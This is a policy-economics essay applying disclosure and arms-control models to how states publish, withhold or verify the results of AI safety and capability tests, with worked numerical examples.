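The problem arises because A could still gain by proving more after a pass. Dai and colleagues call an estimate "non-credible" if the sender could do better by revealing the truth in some case the estimate allows. Here, that means any estimate above 0 and below 2/3. At 3/4, A already has the full agreement, so B has no reason to suspect that A is looking for better evidence. For a broad class of games, Dai and colleagues prove that if the sender's best public test produces only credible estimates, there is an equilibrium in which suspicion does not hurt the sender. If the test produces a non-credible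 estimate, then under some beliefs about the sender's capacity, the sender does worse in every equilibrium. These beliefs typically spread the probability over many possibilities. When the receiver is almost sure of the capacity, there is an equilibrium in which the sender loses very little.

This suggests that a public AI test would work best if it were strict enough for a pass to earn the best response B can offer. Relying on a known testing capacity looks much less promising, because many AI tests require only a copy of the model and some computing time, while an extra drug trial requires patients, doctors and often years of work. B might be able to count the tests run on hardware that both states monitor, but it would also have to know that A had no copy of the model anywhere else.

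### How sure B can be that A has tested

A country's p varies from one danger to another. Well-known test suites raise p for the dangers they cover, but B may have no idea whether A has tested the same model for some unusual kind of sabotage.

A public testing institute raises p only for the models it receives. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. A foreign government that assumed AISI tested every leading model would have been wrong to read AISI's silence about these models as a sign of bad results. Access can return quickly, since AISI published results on two OpenAI models in early December.

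Having a strong testing institute can make a government's silence look more suspicious. *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (Gao and Lu, 2024) studies investors who publish evidence about a company and may also find further evidence that helps to interpret it. When a more capable investor publishes only the initial evidence, the market reacts less strongly because it suspects that the investor found the rest and withheld it. B should likewise be more suspicious of a thin report from a country with excellent testers than of the same report from a country with hardly any.

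Whether A is free to publish its results also matters. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that Dye's model is equivalent to one in which every sender has a result but disclosure is free for some and infinitely costly for others. For B, p is therefore the chance that A has a result and can publish it, so a state that has tested thoroughly but classifies every result counts as untested.

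The US moved in this direction in 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, reported in June that the administration had told a testing body affiliated with the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. If such a rule covers good and bad results alike, B learns almost nothing about safety from silence, even if it is certain that the tests took place. But if officials still publish flattering results, B should again be suspicious of the unpublished ones.

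B may not know which tests to ask about. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. In November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A foreign government therefore has trouble estimating how likely it is that a particular test took place and how many tests there were in total.

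Classified military programs are the hardest case. B may not know that a model exists, let alone whether A has tested it. Armies have good reasons to test their own systems, so the chance that a result exists could be high, but the chance that A could publish it is probably very low. B can therefore learn little from A's silence, and A can hide a bad result with little risk of suspicion.

### Whether a state can prove that it didn't test

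If untested states could prove that they were untested, they would do so to get the average rating of 0.5. B would then know that any state still silent was hiding a result, and unraveling would return. Dye's model and its successors assume that untested states can't prove this, and for AI the assumption seems mostly right. A state that has tested can show a log, but an empty log doesn't prove that A hasn't tested, because A might have kept the real one somewhere else.

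A could sometimes prove a narrower claim. AISI might be able to show that a company never gave it a particular model, but this wouldn't show that the company or an intelligence agency had not tested the model. Some tests are also harder to hide. An experiment in which novices attempt laboratory procedures with a model's help needs premises, equipment and participants, so inspectors would be more likely to find traces of it than of a program that ran overnight on a few servers.

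To prove that it had run no tests, A would have to show that it had no opportunity to run any. That might be possible if, since training ended, B's inspectors had monitored every computer able to run the model, but rivals now give each other far less access than that. A and B could more easily run the first test together as soon as training ends, so that A has little time to test the model privately beforehand. Even then, A could have tested earlier versions during training and have a good idea of what the joint test would find.

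Being able to prove ignorance would also have a drawback, because a state that expected a bad result could refuse to test, prove that it hadn't tested, and receive the average rating.

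## Choosing not to test

In the threshold model, chance determines whether a state has a result. In practice, governments choose which tests to run, and a state that doesn't want a bad result can choose not to test for one. This is called strategic ignorance, and whether it benefits the state depends mainly on how B rates a state that hasn't tested.

### How a duty to disclose can stop testing

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) compares two rules for sellers. Under voluntary disclosure, a seller may test its product and keep the result private. Under mandatory disclosure, it may choose not to test, but it must reveal any result it gets. Surprisingly, buyers can learn more under the voluntary rule.

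Under the voluntary rule, every state would test if tests were free and secret. If B rated silent states at 0.5, A could test in private, publish any result above 0.5 and hide the rest. Its rating would stay at 0.5 half the time and average 0.75 the other half, so its expected rating would be 0.625, compared with 0.5 if it didn't test. B can work this out, so it takes silence as a sign of a bad result, and the usual unraveling follows. A state that hadn't tested would get the worst rating, because it couldn't prove that it hadn't tested.

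Now suppose that A has a duty to disclose and B trusts it to comply. When A reports that it has no result, B believes the report and rates A at 0.5. If A tests, it must publish whatever it finds, and its rating will again average 0.5. A gains nothing by testing, so a small cost or a slight dislike of risk is enough to deter A from testing.

Accounts of Matthews and Postlewaite's assumptions differ. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) presents their result as one about costly testing, with the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) says Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that tests were free and that the results couldn't be used to improve the product. The argument works with free tests, and a cost only makes testing less attractive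 under a duty to disclose.

Whether A can test in secret matters more. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) reports a finding by the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica that disclosure requirements never change the possible outcomes if the receiver can watch the sender gather evidence and the sender can prove exactly what it found. The paper contrasts this with hidden research, where a sender may do extra work to counter the suspicion that it is disclosing selectively. A duty to disclose also makes A's claim of ignorance credible only if B thinks A would obey the duty, which is hard for a rival to believe.

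### When tests cost something

If B rates silence at s, a secret test raises A's expected rating by (1 − s)²/2 under the voluntary rule. The gain is 0.125 when s is 0.5 and rises to 0.5 when s is 0. When B expects the other states to test, it rates silence lower, so each state gains more from testing.

If a test costs A the equivalent of 0.1 of a rating point, every state tests. At a cost of 0.3, there are two stable outcomes. If no state tests, B rates silence at 0.5 and a test isn't worth its cost. If every state tests, B rates silence at 0 and each state does better by testing. The average rating is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second every state has also paid 0.3 for a test.

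Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, likewise concludes that voluntary disclosure encourages too much testing. He distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing for sale. An AI test provides mere foreknowledge if B would soon learn the result anyway, but it provides valuable information if it finds a fault in time for A to repair it. Bar-Gill and Porat explain that, in Shavell's model, a duty to disclose leads sellers to test exactly when the benefits justify the cost. This result holds only if the seller and buyer know equally little beforehand and the seller has all the bargaining power. If B could capture part of the benefit of a repair, A might test too little.

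Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that companies learn more about the dangers of their products when they are allowed to withhold bad results, and that this can leave society better off. A duty to disclose makes better use of what companies already know but gives them less reason to test further.

States also usually know more than their rivals before any testing, since developers have usually watched the model during training and have some idea of how it would do. Bar-Gill and Porat give the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor to check. Under a duty to disclose, owners with the worst suspicions may avoid the surveyor so that buyers will mistake them for owners of sounder houses.

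Suppose states have hunches spread evenly from 0 to 1, each hunch is right on average, and B can't see them. A test again costs 0.1, and states must publish the results. States with good hunches test to distinguish themselves, which lowers the average hunch among the rest. In equilibrium, only states with hunches below 0.2 don't test, and B rates them all at 0.1. That rating is correct on average, but the states that most need testing avoid it.

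Bar-Gill and Porat also examine a compromise in which the seller must reveal its findings, but only after the contract is final. This encourages more testing than a duty to disclose beforehand, but less than voluntary disclosure. They note that the law would have to stop buyers from adding a right to cancel if the findings are bad. A treaty that copied this timing would need the same protection.

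### Choosing which test to run

If A does test, it still has to choose a test, and B may not find out which one unless A publishes the result. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study this choice when any test may fail to produce a usable result. If B could see which test A had picked, A's expected rating would be 0.5 whatever it picked, so A would avoid any test that cost money. When B can't see the choice, A tests even if the test costs money.

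Suppose one test produces a usable result 75 per cent of the time and another 96 per cent. If B thinks A is using the first test, it gives A a rating of 1/3 when A is silent. A can then raise its expected rating from 0.5 to about 0.55 by secretly switching to the second test, which gives it more chances to publish good news. B should therefore expect A to use the second test, and lower its rating for silence to 1/6. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the sender always picks the test that gives silence the lowest rating, and they regard this as a broad generalization of unraveling.

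Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, similarly find that the receiver is always better off when it can't watch the sender gather evidence. This suggests that putting inspectors in A's testing laboratories could weaken A's motive to test. But in these models the evidence is already trustworthy, and making it trustworthy is one of the main reasons to send inspectors.

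The tests that senders choose also tend to be too easy. With the 75 per cent test, A needs to prove only that its safety level is above 1/3, the rating it would get for silence, so a pass/fail test at that level is as good for A as a precise measurement. DeMarzo and colleagues measure how informative a test is by the average squared gap between B's rating and the truth. By that measure, the most informative standard in this example would be about 0.58.

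Hidden testing doesn't always hurt the sender, although Dai and colleagues' example showed that it can make an honest public test useless. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies a sender that runs all its tests in private and a receiver that doesn't know how many tests the sender can run. In the paper's example, adapted to states, B thinks A's model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and will sign an agreement only if it thinks the chance of safety is at least 3/4. If A could commit to running a single test and publishing the result, it would choose a test that all safe models and a third of unsafe ones pass.

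Now suppose A can always run one test, and after each test has an even chance of being able to run another. A can use a stricter test that an unsafe model has only a one-in-five chance of passing each time. A repeats the test as often as it can and shows B one pass if it gets any. An unsafe model then has a one-in-three chance of producing at least one pass, just as before, so B still signs. B trusts a pass less because it can't see the other attempts, but the stricter test compensates for that. This works only if B refuses to accept a pass on an easier test.

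### An agreement with a pass mark

Strategic ignorance is most attractive when a system only has to meet a minimum standard in B's judgment. Suppose an agreement allows any system that B judges to be at 0.4 or better. A must report any result it holds, and B judges untested systems at the average of 0.5. A's system would then fail 40 per cent of the time if A tested it, but would always pass untested.

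| A's choice | Chance of passing if B judges untested systems at 0.5 | Chance of passing if B judges them at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test and report | 60% | 60% |
| Don't test | 100% | 0% |

In the first case, A has good reason not to test even if testing is free. B then accepts every system, including the 40 per cent that fall below its standard. The systems it accepts have an average safety level of 0.5, compared with 0.7 if A had tested and B had accepted only those that passed.

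A's choice reverses if B judges untested systems at 0, or at any figure below 0.4. But B may have trouble sticking to such a low figure. If A really hasn't tested, B's honest estimate is 0.5, and a government that wants the agreement will be tempted to act on that estimate. B would need to commit in advance, perhaps through an adverse-inference rule or a treaty duty to test.

A higher pass mark could achieve the same thing without that commitment. If the agreement required 0.6, an untested system, at 0.5, would fail, while a tested one would pass 40 per cent of the time. Not testing protects only states that B already expects to pass, so a country with a reputation for safe AI may have the least reason to test.

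Dropping the duty to report doesn't guarantee testing here. If B accepts silence, A already has the agreement and gains nothing by proving more. If B refuses silence, A tests privately and publishes any result of at least 0.4, so the states that stay silent really have failed. Either outcome can last. Under the threshold model, though, silence is enough for this agreement only while B puts the chance of a secret test at about 56 per cent or less.

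### What ignorance costs the state itself

If A puts an untested system into its power grid or army, its own people are likely to be the first harmed by any fault. Testing gives A the chance to repair the system or keep it out of use.

Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to A, in arbitrary units. A system below 0.4 has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster at home that would do 200 units of harm, so the expected harm is 20. A repair would cost 2. If A tests and the result is bad, it loses the agreement but gains 18 by repairing the system, so it should test. If the chance of disaster were one in twenty, A would gain only 8 and would do better not to test. The gain and the loss both arise only when the result is bad, so the likelihood of a bad result doesn't affect the choice if testing is free. A should test when the expected harm at home, minus the cost of repair, exceeds the value of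 the agreement.

Testing becomes much more attractive to A if A may repair the system and test it again before it reports. After a bad result, A then only has to make the repair and accept some delay. A duty to report every early result immediately would remove this advantage, but it would also make it harder for A to repeat the test until the system passed by luck.

If the harm would fall mostly on other countries, A has less reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell find that companies strictly liable for the harm their products cause are indifferent about revealing the risks, and that voluntary and compulsory disclosure then have the same effect. States rarely face comparable liability for harm abroad. The officials who decide may also give too little weight to harm at home if they will get credit for signing the agreement and expect to leave office before anything goes wrong.

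A government may not run a test even if the benefits would exceed the cost. *Unbalanced Information* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2007) models managers who can buy information that helps them run a company but measures some divisions better than others. A manager who expects to publish the figures shifts resources toward the division that they measure best. This wastes money, and investors who see the figures can infer the waste. The manager may therefore decide not to buy the information, even when it would improve operations by more than it costs. A government with a good test for whether an AI can help with biological weapons but a poor one for sabotage might similarly put too much effort into the first danger, and B would have reason to suspect this.

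### The government that doesn't ask its companies

A government can avoid much of this cost by letting companies test and not asking for the results. The companies can still find and fix faults, and officials can truthfully tell B that the government has no bad result to report. This makes not asking more tempting than banning tests, and probably easier to maintain.

A seller's right to keep quiet gives it little protection if a buyer can ask whether it investigated and got bad news, and the law requires a truthful answer. Bar-Gill and Porat observe that the question turns voluntary disclosure into mandatory disclosure. A government with the legal power to question domestic companies can ask them the same thing. If it has also promised to report what it knows to B, asking could oblige it to pass on the answer.

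A government that never requests test results may still receive some, but its companies are free to volunteer only good news. If they report only results above 0.4, the results in the government's files will average 0.7 when the true average is 0.5. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) analyzes a principal who decides whether to request evidence from an agent that can also gather evidence without a request and censor what it reports. The agent can exploit a policy that ignores earlier results, so the best policies let earlier results affect later requests or decisions.

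B's best response is probably to treat A's government and companies as a single sender. B should ask whether anyone in the country has tested the model, rather than what the government knows. Someone very likely has tested a leading commercial model, so B shouldn't give the government the average rating for being uninformed.

This could be unfair to a government that lacks the legal power or the staff to collect results. B can look for signs that the choice was deliberate, such as A routinely demanding results on most dangers but never on one that an agreement covers. Even then, A's officials lose something by not knowing, because a company may repair faults that would hurt its customers but has less reason to warn the agencies that protect hospitals and power grids from other people's use of its model.

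## When a safety result also reveals military capability

A state may also withhold a good result because the evidence that would reassure a rival could help that rival in a conflict. Economists model this as a disclosure cost to the sender. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, built the best-known model of this kind in 1983 to explain why managers withhold figures that their competitors could use.

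### How a cost keeps good results hidden

Suppose B knows that A has tested, all safety levels from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and publishing a result costs A the equivalent of c rating points. If every state below a threshold t is silent, B rates silence at t/2. A state exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If publishing brings a loss of 0.2, states below 0.4 stay silent and B rates them at 0.2. A state at 0.35 could raise its rating by 0.15 by publishing, which is less than the 0.2 it would lose. If the loss is 0.5 or more, no state gains by publishing.

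In the five-state example, a small cost made no difference because the levels were far apart. On a continuous scale, some states would always gain less from disclosing than the cost, so even a tiny cost keeps them silent. At a cost of 0.01, though, only the worst 2 per cent stay silent.

When B's only doubt is whether A has tested, no state hides a result better than B's rating of silence. With a disclosure cost, some states do. If the cost is 0.2, half of the silent states have results between 0.2 and 0.4, so they are safer than B thinks, but proving it isn't worth the cost.

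Silence can hide much better results if B doesn't know what A would lose by publishing. Suppose half of all states lose nothing by publishing and the other half lose 0.4. B then rates a silent state at about 0.28. States that lose nothing hide only results below that, but the others hide everything below about 0.68. A state with a result of 0.65 and military secrets to protect therefore gets the same rating as a state with a result of 0.1 and no such secrets.

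Verrecchia's cost is the same for every result, which probably isn't true of AI tests. If the cost of disclosure is highest for dangerous models, at 0.4 × (1 − x) for safety level x, states below about 0.44 stay silent. But the cost may instead be highest for safe models, since B learns that A lacks a weapon when A proves its model is bad at hacking. If the cost is 0.4x, every state above 0 publishes, because disclosure costs the states with the worst results almost nothing and the usual unraveling occurs. B therefore needs to know how the cost varies with the result as well as its average size.

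### One test, two readers

Disclosing the results of dangerous-capability tests is likely to carry a high risk for a state because the tests measure something that military planners also want to know. If a model can break into a well-defended network during a test, an army could use it to do the same. A detailed biology result might show which weapons work a state could speed up, and might help others attempt it. Alignment results seem safer to share, since a finding that a model follows its developers' instructions reveals little about what it could do to an enemy.

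AISI's December 2026 test, in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, shows how a safety result can also reveal military capability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is the technical report, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarizes the running costs and caveats. The readings in the table are inferred from those facts.

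| Finding | What it suggests about safety | What it suggests to a rival's military |
|---|---|---|
| Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed | The danger has grown quickly | The newest American models offer something the previous ones didn't |
| A typical run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, against $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra | Attackers without much money may soon be able to do this | How many operations a given budget would buy, and how fast the price is falling |
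| The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack | Well-staffed networks may be safer than the result implies | Active defense may be worth paying for |
| AISI had switched off the models' safeguards | The public versions may be less dangerous | A government with unrestricted access might get the full performance |

The caveats matter to both readers. Zorz notes that the network was small and had no real users or cloud services, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. A rival that saw only the headline could overestimate or underestimate the models' abilities.

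In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew the defensive conclusion, telling all organizations that progress in frontier AI has changed the risks they face. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and most senior intelligence official, had already described earlier American models as a threat to China. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported in September that Chen had named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure, though he didn't allege that anyone had used them against China.

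That reaction could have some benefit for safety. According to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), the hacking ability of leading models has changed how Beijing sees AI's dangers, and AI agents acting without oversight would be among its main concerns. Alarming capability results might therefore make a rival more willing to discuss safety while also giving it a reason to catch up.

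The AISI case differs from the simple model in that a British institute published facts about American models. Britain got most of the credit for the warning, while the United States probably bore part of any military disadvantage.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs, and how much it can bear

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because of a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the access that reassures a rival about compliance can also help it militarily. This tradeoff can prevent an agreement even when it would save both sides a great deal of money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete because a state could always dispel that fear by allowing inspections.

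In their model, state A may arm and state B may monitor it (Coe and Vaynman use the letters the other way round). The two states repeatedly divide something they both want. In each round, B either makes an offer or takes a costly step such as attacking A, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. A decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. A can then secretly invest in new weapons, at a cost k and with a chance λ of success. B never gets a false alarm, and if the investment doesn't succeed at once, B detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when A is open to monitoring.

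When A is closed, B has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Openness could mean inspectors, overflights or voluntary reports, and the model is relevant to AI safety tests because it covers such reports. Coe and Vaynman point out that readers of a voluntary report may infer things the sender never meant to reveal. In the model, openness may therefore improve B's prospects in a war or an arms race and worsen A's.

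An agreement has to meet a transparency requirement, meaning that B must be likely enough to catch A for A to comply. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding arms spending and conflict, and is the most B can offer A as a reward. G is what A would gain from having the new weapons, compared with being caught. The expression in brackets is the chance that A loses its reward, either because B detects the attempt or because the weapons work and B finds out about them.

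Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 0.1. The temptation on the right-hand side is then 5, and B needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. Faster weapons programs need closer monitoring. If λ rises to 0.12, the minimum chance rises to 57 per cent.

The agreement also has to meet a security requirement. If monitoring reveals too much, B would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement, and A would have reason to shut the monitors out and arm openly. The agreement can last only if the total value available is at least as great as the sum of what B could get by exploiting A's openness and what A could get by closing up and arming. B's potential gain grows as A reveals more, so there is a limit to how open A can safely be.

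For the example above, in which B needs a 44 per cent chance of detection, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| B's chance of detection without A's help | Highest chance A can safely allow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doesn't matter | An agreement without inspections or reports |
| 20% | 60% | An agreement with enough openness for a 44–60% chance |
| 20% | 40% | No agreement |

Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempted A was to cheat. The monitoring wouldn't have to be perfect, because B would learn of any cheating soon enough to be no worse off than without an agreement, and both sides would save money in the meantime. This surprising result implies that negotiators should worry less about how tempting it is to cheat and more about what else inspectors would see.

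Coe and Vaynman find evidence of the tradeoff in negotiations over Iraq's weapons and in arms negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. The arms races in those cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that the problem is common, but it doesn't mean that the tradeoff caused all of that spending, since negotiations can fail for several reasons at once.

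The tradeoff is worse when other secrets are kept at the same sites. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. A state could do the weapons work quickly at any of many military bases, so inspectors would need access to far more places that have nothing to do with the ban. By the same logic, a company's test of a commercial model in a civilian data center should be much easier to share than an army's test on its own computers.

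The tradeoff is also worse for secretive governments, because inspectors have less left to discover where a free press already reports on the economy and the armed forces. In Verrecchia's model, an open country might face a disclosure cost of 0.05 and would publish any result above 0.1, while a closed one might face a cost of 0.3 and would publish only results above 0.6. B should then rate silence at 0.05 from the open country and 0.3 from the closed one, and so interpret the more secretive country's silence more generously.

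### Why AI is a hard case

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the tradeoff to AI, using the example of an agreement under which the US and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. The agreement covers chip use, which is easier to observe than a model's safety, so the difficulties Daley finds probably apply at least as strongly to test results.

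Daley draws on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who classify technologies by two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Monitors need to see more when the two look alike. The second is integration, or how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used in both, monitors who come to check one thing also see many others.

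| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognize | Long-range missiles: the easiest case | Warships and combat aircraft: limits are possible with restricted access |
| Military use is hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: states have accepted intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: states have reached almost no agreements |

AI models seem to belong in the bottom right-hand corner. The same model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid, and an observer can't tell from its appearance which it is doing. Daley thinks the data centers used to train such models are a more mixed case. They are fairly easy to find because they are large, consume a lot of power and depend on a concentrated chip industry. But a single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysts and the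 military. A monitor checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from permitted data. A series of apparently harmless records might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival can store the records and analyze them again later with better systems. A state that agrees to monitoring today therefore has to guess what its rival will be able to infer in several years.

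Daley describes a feedback loop in which A's fear of spying leads it to restrict what it shares, leaving B less certain that A is complying. Opponents of the agreement in B's government use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. A can meet it only by allowing more intrusive monitoring, which revives its fear of spying. In the early 1960s, for example, when American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, the dispute was really about how much doubt they could tolerate.

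In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Daley argues that better analysis lowers the amount of openness A can safely allow, while more efficient training methods and political pressure raise the amount B needs. The argument is plausible, but Daley does not measure how fast either amount is changing, and better analysis would also help B detect cheating without A's cooperation. Whether an agreement becomes harder or easier to reach depends on which effect is larger.

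One reason to consider test reports as a series, rather than one at a time, is that a rival can use the series to estimate the rate of progress, even if each result reveals little of military value. AISI reported in April 2026 that a model had completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by December two models had completed a much harder one.

### Whether rivals are safer when they know each other's capabilities

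Coe and Vaynman focus on how openness can harm the state that opens itself. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, instead ask whether a race becomes more or less dangerous for everyone when the competitors know each other's capabilities.

In the model, two states race to build a powerful technology such as an advanced AI system. Each has a randomly drawn research capability x and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. When the winner uses the technology, there is a probability of 1 − s, based on the winner's s, of a disaster that harms both states equally. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins without a disaster, where η measures the enmity between the two states.

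The better performer doesn't always win. If the two performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first state's chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while researchers are still looking for an approach that works, and high once they know how to turn resources into progress.

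Making capabilities public can reduce or increase the danger, depending on the gap it reveals. States compete less fiercely when they discover they are far apart, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the laggard has little hope of catching up. If they discover they are close, they cut their precautions to get ahead. This second effect is clearest when the race is so decisive that the better performer is certain to win. If enmity is 0.9, a leader with a capability lead of 0.9 takes full precautions. With a lead of 0.45, it chooses a precaution level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With a lead of 0.09, the chance is 90 per cent.

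In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than secrecy. When two states know they are level, giving up 0.01 of precaution raises a state's chance of winning by about 12 percentage points if decisiveness (m) is 50, but by only about 1 point if m is 5. The temptation to cut corners therefore falls quickly as decisiveness falls. When capabilities are secret, states respond less to a fall in decisiveness, because the eventual winner is typically well ahead of its rival and small changes in precaution barely affect its chances. For one set of parameters plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness is safer when m is below 6, and secrecy is safer above that.

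They also find that states would be at least as safe if they didn't know their own capabilities either, because neither could tell whether taking fewer precautions would help. Such ignorance is hard to create deliberately, since a state usually has some idea of what its own laboratories can do. The risk also rises if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares more of the benefit with its rival.

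Applied to AI, the model suggests that publishing capability results is most dangerous when two states are close in the race and both believe a small lead will decide it. Daley makes the related point that if an early lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leading state has no reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival. Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model also compares worlds in which capabilities are secret or public, but doesn't let states choose whether to disclose them.

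The model also concerns information about capability, and a safety report need not contain much of that. Evidence that a new method makes AI agents behave more reliably could spread without showing either state who is ahead. Much of the advice that follows from this literature is therefore to separate safety information from capability information, as the following proposals try to do.

### Publishing only a pass or a fail

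A state could publish whether its model met a standard and keep the details secret. This should lower the disclosure cost, because a rival would learn nothing directly about running times, prices or methods.

However, reports that lower A's payoff less don't always leave B better informed. Suppose that publishing a full test log lowers A's payoff by 0.2, as before, and that publishing a certificate showing only that A's safety level is above some standard lowers it by 0.05. If A can choose between them, it will publish the full log only if its level is more than 0.3 above the standard, since otherwise the better rating isn't worth the extra loss.

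| | No certificate | Standard of 0.1 | Standard of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full log | Above 0.4 | Above 0.4 | Above 0.7 |
| Publish only the certificate | – | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Stay silent | Below 0.4 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.4 |

With a standard of 0.1, B still gets every full log it got before and can also tell apart two groups of states that used to be silent. With a standard of 0.4, the silent group stays the same size, and states that used to publish full logs switch to the certificate. In this example, a certificate is useful to B only if the standard is low enough to attract states that would otherwise publish nothing.

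A label alone can also reveal a lot about a model's capabilities. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out this level. A rival that read only the word "Critical" would learn something important about American capabilities. If the label ruled that level out, the rival would learn that the model had neither ability, or at least that the testers hadn't found one.

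Labels also leave out context. "Solved" would accurately summarize AISI's December test but omit the disabled safeguards, the missing defenders and the configuration mistake. B might then have to ask for the details that A wanted to protect.

### Proving a narrow claim

Cryptography offers a way to make a short report believable. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, A could prove that a particular model scored below an agreed limit on an agreed test without handing over the model or the log.

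This could ease the tradeoff considerably, because B's confidence would no longer depend on seeing everything. Daley calls the underlying goal "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Recent research has measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but Daley doesn't think this shows that the approach would withstand a hostile state.

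A well-designed cryptographic proof limits what its own record reveals, if its technical assumptions hold. It can't stop B from combining the result with satellite images, job advertisements or intercepted messages. It also doesn't show whether the test was good or whether A's army uses the same model. The proof can't hide its conclusion either, so if A proves that its model can't break into a certain kind of network, B learns that A lacks that weapon.

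Some of the remaining questions are political. Daley notes that no proof can determine how much risk Washington or Beijing should accept, or whom they should trust to judge ambiguous evidence. Daley suggests that government agencies, companies and independent scientists should test what monitoring systems detect and what information they leak before the two sides become fixed in their negotiating positions. This would give them at least some shared facts.

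### Making disclosure conditional

Conditional disclosure restricts what B can do with the information, whereas certificates and proofs reduce what B learns. It is closer to addressing the source of the problem in Coe and Vaynman's model, where A could safely be open if B could commit not to exploit what it saw.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) works out this remedy in detail. In its example, the country keeps inspectors out to protect its weak point. An attacker that has to guess where the weak point is will be deterred, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. An inspection would reveal the location and remove that deterrent, so the attacker has to commit not to attack before the inspection takes place.

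DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others were punishing it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. The players who keep to the arrangement reveal their information to each other, and if one deviates, the rest punish it and reveal nothing to it.

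Each side's decision depends on the other's, so two computer programs that checked each other before acting could keep checking forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability. That makes the programs slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1 per cent, a player could gain at most about 2 per cent of the game's largest payoff by deviating.

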